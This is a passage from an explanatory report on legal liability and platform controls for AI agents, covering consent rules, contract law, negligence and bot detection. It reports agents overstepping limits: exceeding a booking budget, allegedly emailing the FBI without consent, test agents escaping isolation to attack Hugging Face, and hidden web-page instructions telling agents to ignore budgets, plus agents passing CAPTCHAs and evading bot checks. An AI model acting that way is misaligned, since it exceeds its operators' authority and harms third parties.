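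People who receive calls or texts can currently withdraw consent by any reasonable method, so an agent has to recognize "please don't ring me again" as a refusal, even in the middle of a conversation. The law firm Kelley Drye lists words that count as a refusal by text, such as "stop", "quit" and "unsubscribe", and the caller has at most ten business days to comply. The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a draft order for its meeting of 30 September 2026, would let callers specify a single method instead and treat a refusal of one type of informational call as applying only to that type. The changes it lists don't affect the ruling on AI voices.

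The 2024 ruling has been somewhat less secure since *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), in which the Supreme Court held that trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the TCPA in private lawsuits. A judge could therefore decide independently whether an AI voice is "artificial". Judges will probably decide that it is, so operators should assume that the ruling still describes the law.

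Private lawsuits are the main financial risk. People who receive unlawful calls can claim $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the rules wilfully. Government fines are a less certain risk. The Congressional Research Service reports that neither the FCC nor the Justice Department collected any of the robocall penalties imposed in 2023. Americans received 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026, although many of those were legal.

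### Prior consent in the EU and the UK

The EU's ePrivacy Directive, by contrast, requires a person's prior consent to direct marketing by email or automated calling system. A business may email its own customers about similar products without that consent if it offers an opt-out each time. Member states can decide how far to protect companies, so the rules for business recipients vary.

The UK has kept much the same system in its Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations. Individuals, including sole traders, must normally consent to marketing email, but limited companies need not. An iLands agent selling research by email would normally need consent from a British freelancer, but not from a publisher that is a limited company. Automated marketing calls require consent from companies too. That rule refers to recorded material, which doesn't clearly describe an agent that composes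 its replies during the call, but few operators would want to test the question in court.

As in the United States, a purchase enquiry generally isn't marketing, but Germany is an exception. In two decisions from July 2008, its Federal Court of Justice ruled that enquiries from businesses wanting to buy something count as advertising. The court found that a car dealer that published its fax number had implicitly agreed to receive offers to buy its cars, but that a football club that listed an email address had not agreed to receive a company's proposal to advertise on the club's website. By that reasoning, the organiser's agent could email German venues at their booking addresses, but probably not the homeowners.

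The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also regulates how the agent obtains the address. It protects a named person's work email as well as their private one, even if the address has been published. The organiser needs a legal ground for collecting and using it, most plausibly a "legitimate interest" that the recipient's interests don't outweigh. This ground is fairly easy to argue when the recipient is a venue's sales manager, but harder when the recipient is a homeowner whose address the agent pieced together from a property register and a school newsletter.

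When an agent collects someone's details from elsewhere and uses them to write to that person, the GDPR normally requires that the person be told, no later than in the first message, who is using the data, why, and where it came from. A link to a fuller notice can supply much of this information. Recipients have an absolute right to stop direct marketing by objecting to it. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, such as a parent planning a birthday party, but not the work of an events business.

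Using an address that someone has hidden is especially risky. In December 2024 France's data protection authority fined KASPR, a company that sold professional contact details, €240,000. KASPR had collected details that LinkedIn members had chosen to show only to some people. An agent that uses GitHub's ".patch" trick to find an address that a developer has kept off their profile is doing something similar, though for one person at a time.

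### Before an agent writes to a stranger

An operator can cover most of these rules with the following checks, alongside any duty to disclose that the writer is a bot:

1. Read the list of recipients. Remove anyone who has no evident reason to want the message.
2. Find out where the agent got each address. Don't use addresses that it guessed, or that people had chosen to hide.
3. Decide whether the message promotes anything. If it does, include the postal address, advertising notice and opt-out that CAN-SPAM requires, and get prior consent where the recipient's country demands it.
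4. For a call, check whether the number is a mobile and keep proof of any consent. Check sales calls and texts against the Do Not Call Registry.
5. Check every recipient against a stop list that all the operator's agents share, and against the platform's list if it has one.
6. Set a limit on approaches to each person across all agents, and don't let an agent follow up on silence unless someone has approved it.
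7. Approve the first message personally, including what the agent may agree to in later replies. The organiser's agent could ask for quotes but leave acceptance to the organiser.
8. Send a test message and refuse it. Make sure that the refusal reaches a person and stops every agent, including any that use a different account.
9. Keep the message, the source of the address and the approval, so that someone can answer a complaint.

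## Who is bound and who is liable

An events organiser told an agent to spend at most $2,500 on a venue, and it made a non-refundable booking for $4,000. The organiser could object that no human agreed to that price. In the United States, that objection is not enough on its own, because the law has for decades allowed software to make a contract without a human reviewing it.

### Contracts that nobody reviewed

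The main rules are in the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model law for American states. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person's review. The drafters' example was a carmaker's computer that orders parts within preset limits, but an AI agent that fills in a booking form also fits the definition. The drafters thought software might one day "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and expected courts to adapt the definition if it did.

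Under section 14 of UETA, two parties can form a contract through their programs even if no individual saw the terms or knew what the programs did. A contract can also result when a program deals with a person, for example when the organiser's agent emails an offer and a venue manager accepts it. Massachusetts has adopted the two-program rule word for word in its General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*.

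The drafters explained that the intention a contract needs "flows from the programing and use of the machine". Proskauer sees a difficulty with AI agents, because one company programs the agent and someone else uses it. A provider could design its agent to favour a partner's shop even when another shop is cheaper. The operator would then have good reason to complain to the provider, but the bias probably wouldn't cancel a purchase from a shop that knew nothing about it.

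UETA leaves the rest of contract law in place, so the venue still has to show an offer, an acceptance and that the terms were presented fairly. It also has to connect the agent to the organiser. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the drafters' comments count what a person's electronic agent does as the person's own act. The venue can prove the connection with a login record, a payment card or the content of the emails. This is harder if the agent registered under an invented name.

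An agent can also receive messages on its operator's behalf. Under section 15, an email counts as received when it reaches a system that the recipient uses for that kind of message, even if no individual knows it is there. If the organiser lets a Dot handle bookings from its own email address, a venue could send notice of a cancellation deadline there, and the deadline could pass before anyone read the email.

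The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule. A contract doesn't lose its effect solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound" (U.S. Code, *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, 2010). The Act doesn't define that phrase, so courts have to use other law to decide whose action it was. E-SIGN matters most in New York, whose own electronic signature law doesn't mention electronic agents.

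The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It has no binding force until a country enacts it. It is more recent than the American statutes and expressly covers systems whose output isn't fully predictable. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. For the venue booking, these factors mostly point to the organiser, although OpenAI controls a good deal of how a Dot behaves. The Model Law leaves any claim the organiser has against the provider to other law.

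Under these rules, a platform that bans agents and wants to enforce its terms of service against an operator who never saw them has to argue that the agent's click counted as the operator's agreement, even though the terms prohibited the agent from clicking. The platform can argue this consistently, since people can agree to a contract and break it at the same moment. But it can't easily hold the operator to its terms while also maintaining that no contract existed.

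### Actual and apparent authority

When one person acts for another, lawyers call the first the agent and the second the principal. The agent can commit the principal to a contract if the agent has either of two kinds of authority.

Actual authority comes from what the principal has told the agent, as the agent reasonably understands it. It includes whatever is normally necessary to do the job. An assistant whose employer says "book us a venue for up to $2,500" has actual authority to sign a $2,200 booking form, but not one for $4,000.

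Apparent authority comes from what the principal has led the other side to believe. If the organiser has given the assistant the title "events manager" and honoured its earlier bookings, a venue can reasonably assume that a $4,000 booking is authorised. The private limit of $2,500 doesn't matter unless the venue knew about it or should have. The assistant can't create apparent authority alone by telling the venue "I'm allowed to do this", because the venue's belief has to come from something the organiser did.

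An AI agent isn't an agent in this legal sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American case law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A legal agent consents to act for someone, owes that person loyalty and obedience, and can be sued. A human assistant who ignored the limit might have to compensate the organiser, and one who falsely claimed authority might have to compensate the venue. Software has no money and can't be a defendant, so agency law can't make it compensate either of them.

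Courts have held companies responsible for what their computers do, with results close to those of agency law. In 1972 a federal appeals court made State Farm honour a car insurance policy that its computer had mistakenly reinstated after a customer's accident. The court blamed the error on the company's staff and gave no weight to the fact that a computer had processed the policy. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue a claim that Workday, whose software screens applicants, had acted as the agent of employers that used its software. The alleged agent was Workday itself, which can be sued, not its software.

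It matters in practice whether a court treats an AI agent as a tool or as something like an employee. If the agent is a tool, its email is the organiser's email, and the organiser is responsible for nearly everything in it. If the court borrows the rules on authority, the organiser can also argue that nothing they did gave the venue a reasonable belief that the agent was allowed to make this booking. That argument would be fairly strong if the agent wrote from an unfamiliar address and the organiser had never dealt with the venue. The venue could reply that the organiser signalled the agent was allowed to make bookings by choosing to send out one that could.

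Samir Chopra and Laurence White supported the borrowing approach in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), partly because it gives operators a fair defense when the other side should have known something was wrong. The American statutes and UNCITRAL mostly treat the agent as a tool, which is simpler and safer for a seller.

### Mistakes and the chance to correct them

UETA gives some protection to a person who makes a mistake while dealing with somebody else's program. Under section 10, the person can undo the transaction if the program gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. They must:

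1. promptly tell the other side about the mistake and that they didn't intend to be bound,
2. return what they received, or destroy it if told to,
3. not have used it or benefited from it.

The contract can't take this right away, though the right normally doesn't arise if a screen shows the person the order and asks them to confirm it. Many websites do this, but an AI agent negotiating by email may not do anything equivalent. If a venue manager types $400 instead of $4,000 and the organiser's agent accepts at once, the manager may be able to escape the contract. An operator can avoid this by having the agent repeat the price and date and wait for confirmation.

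Section 10 gives much less protection to an operator whose own agent makes the mistake, because its right to undo covers only errors by individuals. The drafters called a program's error a "system error" and generally left it to the ordinary law of mistake. The right also wouldn't help an organiser who accidentally typed $25,000 into the instructions, because the organiser made that error with their own agent, not the venue's.

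Under ordinary US contract law, it is hard to escape a contract because of a mistake that only one side made. The mistake must concern something basic and matter a great deal. The other side must also have caused it or had reason to know of it, unless enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. Even then, the claim fails if the mistaken party took the risk of being wrong. A court could well decide that someone who lets an agent book without approval has taken that risk.

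The best-known case about mistakes in deals between programs is *Quoine v. B2C2*, from Singapore. In 2017 a fault at Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange led to trades at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed them, and B2C2, which had profited, sued. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld the trades. To decide whether B2C2 had known about a mistake, the court looked at what the person who programmed its trading software had known. That test works for software that follows its programmer's rules, but it is less useful for an AI agent. No programmer decided what the organiser's agent would do about a $4,000 venue, so a court would probably have to look at what the operator and the provider knew when they set it up and let it run.

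Article 8 of the UNCITRAL Model Law is an optional rule for unexpected automated actions. Under it, the other party can't rely on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. According to the guide, the rule is meant for surprises that would have led the user to refuse the contract or want fundamentally different terms.

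In the EU, online traders must let consumers find and correct typing errors before placing an order, unless the contract is made entirely by email. Consumers can also cancel many online purchases within 14 days, but probably not a venue booking, because this right excludes leisure services booked for a particular date.

### Does the $4,000 booking bind the organiser?

The organiser is probably bound by the booking if the agent used an ordinary checkout page that showed the price and the cancellation terms. The organiser chose the agent, gave it the task of finding a venue and let it make bookings. The venue saw a normal customer and couldn't have known about the limit. Under Section 14, the organiser can't escape the contract just because nobody reviewed the booking. The law of mistake doesn't help the organiser much either, because the venue had no reason to suspect a mistake. The result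 would be the same in a country that had enacted Article 8, since the article's second condition isn't met.

The answer could change if the agent had told the venue about the budget. Suppose it wrote "we can spend up to $2,500", received a quote for $4,000 and replied "we accept". The organiser could then argue that the venue had reason to know of the mistake or, if the court borrows agency rules, that the agent had no apparent authority. Neither argument is certain to succeed, because customers do sometimes exceed their budgets. The venue would be in a much better position if the manager had asked "are you sure?"

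A court might enforce the booking but not the non-refundable term if the venue hid that term behind an inconspicuous link. The agent may well have read the linked text, which humans rarely do, and it isn't clear whether that should count against the organiser.

A principal who learns of an unauthorised deal and then takes advantage of it has ratified it, meaning accepted it after the fact. An organiser who sends out invitations with the venue's address will find it very hard to argue later that the agent lacked authority. It is better to tell the venue immediately and ask it to release the date. If the organiser hasn't paid and the venue finds another customer, the venue may have little loss to claim, although a reasonable cancellation charge in the contract could still apply.

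Disputing the card payment raises the same legal question. Federal law generally limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but use counts as unauthorised only if the person using the card lacks "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder gets no benefit from it. A venue booking by an agent that was given the card for that purpose doesn't easily fit that definition. The organiser would have an even weaker case after approving the $4,000 total in a payment app.

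This is a prediction, because courts have decided few cases about AI agents. In the Amazon case, the Ninth Circuit found "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for them (quoted in McCarthy).

### The email to the FBI

In September 2026 a user claimed that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from their Gmail account without permission, according to Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026). The user may have approved the email without noticing, given a broad instruction that covered it, or misdescribed what happened.

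The allegation still shows how authority can be disputed. Connecting a Gmail account lets an agent send email, but doesn't mean the user wanted it to write to the FBI. Finding out would require the user's instructions, the permission settings at the time, any approval prompt and the record of what the agent did. The provider probably holds most of this.

If an agent emails the FBI from its user's address, the FBI sees only an email from the user. If the email were an offer to sell something, the recipient could make a reasonable case for relying on it. A crime report is different because the sender isn't making a contract. Knowingly and wilfully making a false statement to the FBI is a federal crime, so a user who didn't know about the email shouldn't be guilty of it. The user might still have to explain the email to an investigator, and a third person named in it could suffer more than the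 user.

### Negligence

People harmed by an agent often have no contract with its operator or provider, so they usually have to prove negligence. This means showing that someone owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused them harm. California's general rule, summarised in a bill analysis for the California Legislature (2025), makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill".

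An operator could be negligent by giving an agent more access than its task requires, turning off approvals for risky actions, or continuing to run it after it has gone wrong. A provider could be negligent by releasing an agent without adequate testing or by ignoring reports of a dangerous fault. Both can be at fault for the same harm. If Muse did give out a Facebook seller's home address without approval, as the seller alleged, a court would want to know what the settings allowed and whether Meta knew this could happen.

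Responsibility is easier to assign when the same company builds and runs the agents. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to a follow-up investigation described by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. No customer had given the agents a task, so only OpenAI could be blamed for their instructions. A negligence claim would depend on whether OpenAI had isolated them carefully enough.

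American courts usually don't let people recover a purely financial loss from a stranger who was careless, so negligence law leaves out much of the harm these agents could cause. If an agent's mistaken email causes a venue to turn away another customer, the venue may lose $3,000 without any injury or property damage. To recover it, the venue would need an exception, a contract or a different claim, such as fraud or defamation. The 15 homeowners who received unwanted emails have an even weaker case, since annoyance normally isn't enough.

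Employers are liable for harm that employees negligently cause in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Software isn't an employee, so this rule doesn't automatically apply to it. A company that replaces a careless booking clerk with an AI agent that makes the same mistakes could therefore face less liability, unless a court extends the rule or finds that the company itself was negligent. That seems hard to justify to the person harmed.

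The Ninth Circuit's ruling for Perplexity covers only access under the CFAA, so a tort claim over what the Assistant does remains possible, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Calling the Assistant a tool doesn't protect Perplexity from every claim, since companies that make dangerous tools can be liable for them. Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, expects courts to look closely at what providers do to help their users. He warns that providers could become legally responsible at a point nobody can yet identify, with inconsistent rulings and high defence costs in the meantime.

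### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The most cited case on chatbot liability is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the decision, the chatbot suggested that he could apply for one after buying a ticket, but Air Canada's staff later told him that this wasn't allowed.

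Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It reasoned that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website. *Re: Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Low, 2024) identifies the "remarkable submission" passage as one of the two most important in the decision.

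The tribunal found that Air Canada owed a duty of care to people using its chatbot and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). Moffatt's loss was purely financial, but negligent misrepresentation covers such losses when someone reasonably relies on careless information from a party that owes them a duty of care.

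The Moffatt decision is a weak precedent. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem only superficially. It also concerned a chatbot on the company's own site, where customers naturally expect reliable information. A stranger who gets an unexpected email from an agent has less reason to rely on it. Still, it is hard to imagine a higher court accepting that a chatbot should pay its own damages.

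### California's AB 316

California has put a similar principle into statute. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor signed on 13 October 2025, took effect at the start of 2026. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law covers operators, providers and model developers.

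*California AB 316* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, doesn't make anyone automatically liable. It preserves every other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. Someone suing over an agent's false email still has to prove their claim in the usual way.

The prohibited argument will be hard to tell from the permitted ones. An operator can't argue "the agent did it, not me", but can argue "nobody could have foreseen that an agent asked to find a venue would accuse the venue's owner of fraud", which sounds quite similar. The second argument depends on evidence about what a careful person would have expected. It should also get weaker over time, because each publicised incident makes the next one easier to foresee.

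UNCITRAL's Model Law has a comparable rule for contracts. Under Article 10, using an automated system does not by itself excuse a failure to comply with the law, unless other law provides otherwise.

### Defective products

Product liability lets an injured person claim from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless, at least for some kinds of defect. American courts disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother whose teenage son had died proceed with product liability claims against Character Technologies, which runs a chatbot app. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Even where software counts as a product, most states don't allow product liability claims for purely financial loss, so the organiser couldn't use one to recover the extra $1,500.

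The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Many of today's agents came out before that date, but a later update that substantially modifies an agent can bring it under the new rules.

Under the Directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was negligent. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume one in some cases where the technology makes proof excessively difficult. These rules should help people who can't inspect an AI model. The manufacturer can't use its terms of service to exclude its liability to injured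 people.

The Directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of data that people don't use for professional purposes. If a defect causes an agent to delete a family's photographs, the family may have a claim. But the Directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy on their own, and companies can't claim under it, so the overpriced venue, the leaked home address and the lost business customer fall outside it. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may protect the people who write a program such as OpenClaw. A company that builds that software into a product it sells doesn't get the exemption.

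The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. National law therefore still governs most claims for financial loss.

### Who bears the loss in five situations

Unless otherwise noted, each row of the table covers a purchase the agent made from a seller who did nothing wrong. The operator often has to pay the seller and then try to recover the money from someone else.

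| What happened | Who probably bears the loss | How certain | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent followed its instructions | The operator | High | The seller misled the agent or hid an important term |
| The agent misread its instructions | The operator | Fairly high | The seller had reason to notice the mistake |
| The agent exceeded a limit | The operator, if the seller didn't know about the limit | Fairly high | The seller knew the limit, or the provider promised to enforce it |
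| Text on a web page manipulated the agent | Whoever planted the text or, if nobody can find them, usually the operator | Low | The seller planted the text, or the provider ignored a known weakness |
| The agent had a defect | The operator at first, with a possible claim against the provider | Low for financial loss, higher in the EU for injury, property damage or lost personal data | The provider's terms, consumer law and proof of the defect |

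Manipulation is the hardest case because an agent can mistake text on a web page for an instruction from its operator. If a venue's page contained hidden instructions for agents to ignore their budgets, the organiser would have a strong argument that the venue had deceived them. But if a stranger planted the text in a review, both the venue and the organiser would be innocent. A court would then probably ask which of them could more easily have prevented the loss, though the provider may have been better placed to prevent it than either. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that even S. 5051, a Senate bill about consumers' agents, doesn't settle who should bear such losses or when an agent binds its user.

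Providers use their contracts to shift losses to the operator. Proskauer found that the terms of early agent products generally disclaimed responsibility for what the product did and required users to cover claims arising from its use. A court may refuse to enforce unfair terms, especially against consumers. The terms also don't bind strangers, so a homeowner harmed by an agent can still sue the provider. The provider could then try to recover the money from the operator.

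### Who ought to pay?

An operator with almost no money is a useful test of each of the three main proposals. Suppose a student with $300 in the bank runs an OpenClaw agent on a laptop. The agent writes to a caterer's customers and falsely claims that the caterer failed a hygiene inspection, and the caterer loses $40,000 in orders.

On one view, operators should pay because they choose to use the agent and benefit from it. UNCITRAL starts from this position for contracts, where a business using an automated system bears the risk of what it produces. *Employed Algorithms* (2023), by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis, similarly argues that companies should answer for harm caused by algorithms they control and benefit from, much as they do for harm caused by their employees. Making operators liable gives them a good reason to set limits and check messages. This works well when the operator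 can pay, as a hotel chain can, but the caterer who wins a $40,000 judgment against the student will collect very little of it.

Others would make the provider pay. The idea goes back to Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which argued for placing losses on whoever could have avoided them most cheaply. David Vladeck, in *Machines Without Principals* (2014), favoured strict liability for the makers of driverless cars when nobody can explain why an accident happened, so they would pay without anyone proving fault. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

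A provider isn't always the party that could have prevented the harm most easily, though it can fix a fault for millions of users at once and can usually afford to pay damages. If the student switched off every approval and told the agent to "destroy" a rival caterer, the student could have avoided the harm by doing neither. An operator who never has to pay has little reason to be careful. No provider hosts an OpenClaw agent, so the caterer would have to seek damages from the volunteers who wrote the program or the company that trained the model, and neither may have had a practical way to stop the email.

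The remaining proposal combines strict liability with compulsory insurance. In 2020 the European Parliament recommended this for operators of high-risk AI systems, but the recommendation never became law. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that developers of the most advanced AI should be strictly liable and carry insurance, mainly because some harms could be too large for any company to pay for afterwards. Insurance deals with the problem of the penniless student better than the other proposals, as long as the student has a policy.

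Insuring agents against ordinary losses might not cost much. As an invented example, if one agent in 10,000 caused a $5,000 loss each year, covering 10 million agents would cost about $5 million, or 50 cents per agent, before the insurer's expenses. The main difficulty is that agents don't fail independently. One bad update could make 100,000 of them each cause a $500 loss on the same afternoon, for a total of $50 million. Insurers dislike this type of risk. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI.

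It seems best to combine the proposals. Operators should normally be bound by the contracts their agents make, because sellers can't investigate every customer's private instructions. Providers that host agents should have to carry insurance that pays for harm to strangers when the operator can't, and should be able to recover the money from an operator who was reckless. This would cover most users of Dots and Muse without requiring each to buy a policy.

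It wouldn't reach the student with the laptop. A platform could ask for proof of insurance or a deposit before letting such an agent message many people, but the student's agent could send its emails from an ordinary mailbox. The caterer also couldn't sue anybody until someone worked out that the agent belonged to the student.

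## How a platform recognises an agent at sign-up

A platform can most easily find out who runs an agent before giving the agent an account. But it first has to notice that an agent is filling in the sign-up form, which is hardest when the agent runs in the operator's own browser. The platform can combine several signals, but none is conclusive.

| Signal | What it shows | Cost to honest users | Why it can fail |
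|---|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | What the software calls itself | Almost none | The name can be false, or just the name of an ordinary browser |
| Published network addresses | The request came from a provider's servers | People who share those addresses may get blocked | An agent on a home computer uses a home address |
| Behaviour | How the visitor types, scrolls and moves the pointer | Monitoring, and false alarms for people with unusual habits | Agents change, and so do the tasks |
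| Human test | Somebody or something solved a puzzle | Time, and exclusion of some disabled people | Many agents can solve the puzzles |
| Phone or identity document | Someone controls a number or has a document | Loss of privacy, and exclusion of people who have neither | The operator can pass the check and hand over the account |
| Signed request | Someone with a particular secret key signed the request | Almost none for people, some work for providers | Signing is voluntary |

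### Names and network addresses

An agent may have an honest reason to identify itself as a browser. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) notes that an agent built on Chromium may want to present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly. Network addresses are ambiguous too, because a provider that runs its agents on rented servers uses addresses that belong to the servers' owner.

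Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues ran six web agents on test sites with common defences between January and February 2026 (*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, 2026). Robots.txt files and filters on user-agent strings stopped none of the six. Network addresses helped identify some cloud-based agents, but two of the cloud services mostly used addresses that looked like home connections.

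### How well agents pass human tests

OpenClaw and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome got past every defence in the same experiment, although Claude for Chrome did so with only one of the two models tested. Different tests stopped the other agents. One CAPTCHA stopped most of them, but ChatGPT's agent solved it and then got stuck on Turnstile, a Cloudflare test that mostly checks the browser in the background.

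*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on ten kinds of puzzle on uncluttered pages. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% on average, Gemini 3.1 Pro about 74%, GPT-5.4 70% and the weakest model 9%. The leading models read distorted text almost perfectly, but the best of them solved only 55.5% of the puzzles that involved selecting icons in the right order. Scores fell when the page was cluttered, and further when the test also checked whether the clicks and drags fitted the answer. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones probably do better.

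A site that allows several attempts makes its test much easier to pass. An agent that solves a puzzle 60% of the time has a 93.6% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts, and *COGNITION* (2025) similarly estimates a chance of more than 90%. Real people also need second attempts, so a site can't simply limit everyone to one.

Better puzzles might distinguish people from agents again for a while. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that leading models solved one fairly complex existing type of puzzle 80–90% of the time. They then designed 27 new types, some of which require the visitor to follow movement or remember what happened several steps earlier. People solved nearly all of them, while agents succeeded less than 10% of the time. But the human study was small, and puzzles that depend on movement and careful dragging may be hard for people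 with poor eyesight or a tremor.

### Detecting agents from their behaviour

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven agents with 56 students as they booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum on a test website. The students moved the mouse in continuous paths and typed with irregular pauses, whereas the agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked. A classifier, a program trained to sort visitors by type, told the agents apart from the students and from each other almost perfectly using only their behaviour.

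The classifier did much worse on a task that was missing from its training. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell as low as 0.63. Adding details of the visitor's browser kept the score above 0.93. This combined classifier needed about a minute of activity to reach its best performance, and an agent might finish a short registration form sooner.

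The students were probably too similar to one another to show how often such a detector would mistake people for agents. Someone who navigates with a screen reader may never move a mouse, and a password manager fills in a field all at once. A platform that treats these behaviours as signs of an agent will turn away some of the people who already find registration hardest.

Fayolle and colleagues recognised agents with 99% accuracy by combining network addresses, details of the encrypted connection and browser characteristics. Network addresses alone gave 60%. Accuracy would probably be lower on a real website, because the human visits in the study came from only two computers and the classifier had been trained on examples of every agent.

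Existing tools don't always recognise agents well. When Wang and colleagues switched on Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots, the controls fully blocked only Manus out of the seven agents they tested. Cloudflare lists Manus as a verified bot, so it probably recognised Manus because the agent identified itself.

### Why most flagged accounts can belong to people

Even an accurate detector can flag more people than agents, because people usually make up most of the sign-ups. Suppose a platform gets 1,000,000 sign-ups, all from people or undeclared agents, and its detector catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people. It will flag more people than agents if fewer than about 11,000 of the sign-ups are from agents.

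| | If 2% are undeclared agents | If 0.2% are undeclared agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agents signing up | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Agents flagged | 18,000 | 1,800 |
| People signing up | 980,000 | 998,000 |
| People flagged | 9,800 | 9,980 |
| Share of flagged accounts that belong to people | 35% | 85% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. In the second, the platform would have to cut its false alarms from 1% of people to about 0.02% for nine in ten flagged accounts to belong to agents. Platforms also rarely know which column applies to them, because undeclared agents are hard to count.

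A flag should therefore lead to another check before the platform refuses anyone. If 95% of people pass the second check, the number of people wrongly refused in the first column falls from 9,800 to 490. But if most agents also pass it, the second check mainly wastes people's time.

### Web Bot Auth

Web Bot Auth is a way for agents to identify themselves with a digital signature, so that sites don't have to guess. It works as follows:

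1. The provider creates a secret key and a matching public key. It publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
2. When the agent requests a page, its software signs part of the request, including the name of the site, the address of the public key and an expiry time.
3. The site reads that address and fetches the public key, unless it already has a recent copy.
4. The site uses the key to check the signature and makes sure it hasn't expired.
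5. If the signature is valid, the site applies whatever rules it has for that provider, such as a daily limit on new accounts.

A valid signature proves that the holder of a key published at that address signed the request. Meunier and Major stress that the signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. If a Dot signed its registration at a booking site, the site would learn that the request came from OpenAI's software, but not that the organiser was behind it. Meunier and Major also warn that an individual's key could be used to track that person.

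A site can't tell from a missing signature whether a request came from an agent or a person, because most requests from people's browsers don't have one either. Someone could also copy a valid signature and reuse it before it expires. To limit reuse, Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours and let agents sign more of each request. Patton (2025), a Cloudflare engineer, worried that the method might still not be secure enough and suggested tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it.

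The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, has a working group on Web Bot Auth. On 1 September 2026 the group published the first version of its specification, a draft by Meunier and Major that will expire on 5 March 2027 unless the group updates it. According to the explainer *web-bot-auth*, the work is behind schedule, since the group originally planned to submit its specifications for approval by the end of April 2026.

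Some companies already use the standard, though it isn't final. Fayolle and colleagues found signatures in requests from ChatGPT's agent. Cloudflare checks such signatures for the sites it protects, and other bot-detection companies have started to support them. But Wang and colleagues list Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern as agents that don't use the standard. Amazon complained in September that Muse didn't identify itself, which suggests that Meta wasn't signing Muse's requests to Amazon either.

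### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

A shop that blocks every agent may turn away customers. A Web Bot Auth signature helps the shop recognise an agent's provider, but doesn't show whether the agent has come to buy something or to copy the catalogue. In October 2025, Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol, which it developed with Cloudflare and built on Web Bot Auth, to give merchants more information.

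Under Visa's protocol, the signed request shows whether the agent is browsing or ready to pay. It can also help the shop recognise an existing customer, which might keep the agent from opening a duplicate account. The agent can send payment details in a form that suits the shop's checkout. Visa approves the participating agents, so a small shop can rely on Visa's judgement instead of investigating each provider.

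Visa's approval of an agent would be useful to a booking site that wants the organiser's business, but it would do little for a discussion forum, where agents can cause trouble without buying anything. The approval also doesn't prove that the organiser agreed to a particular booking.

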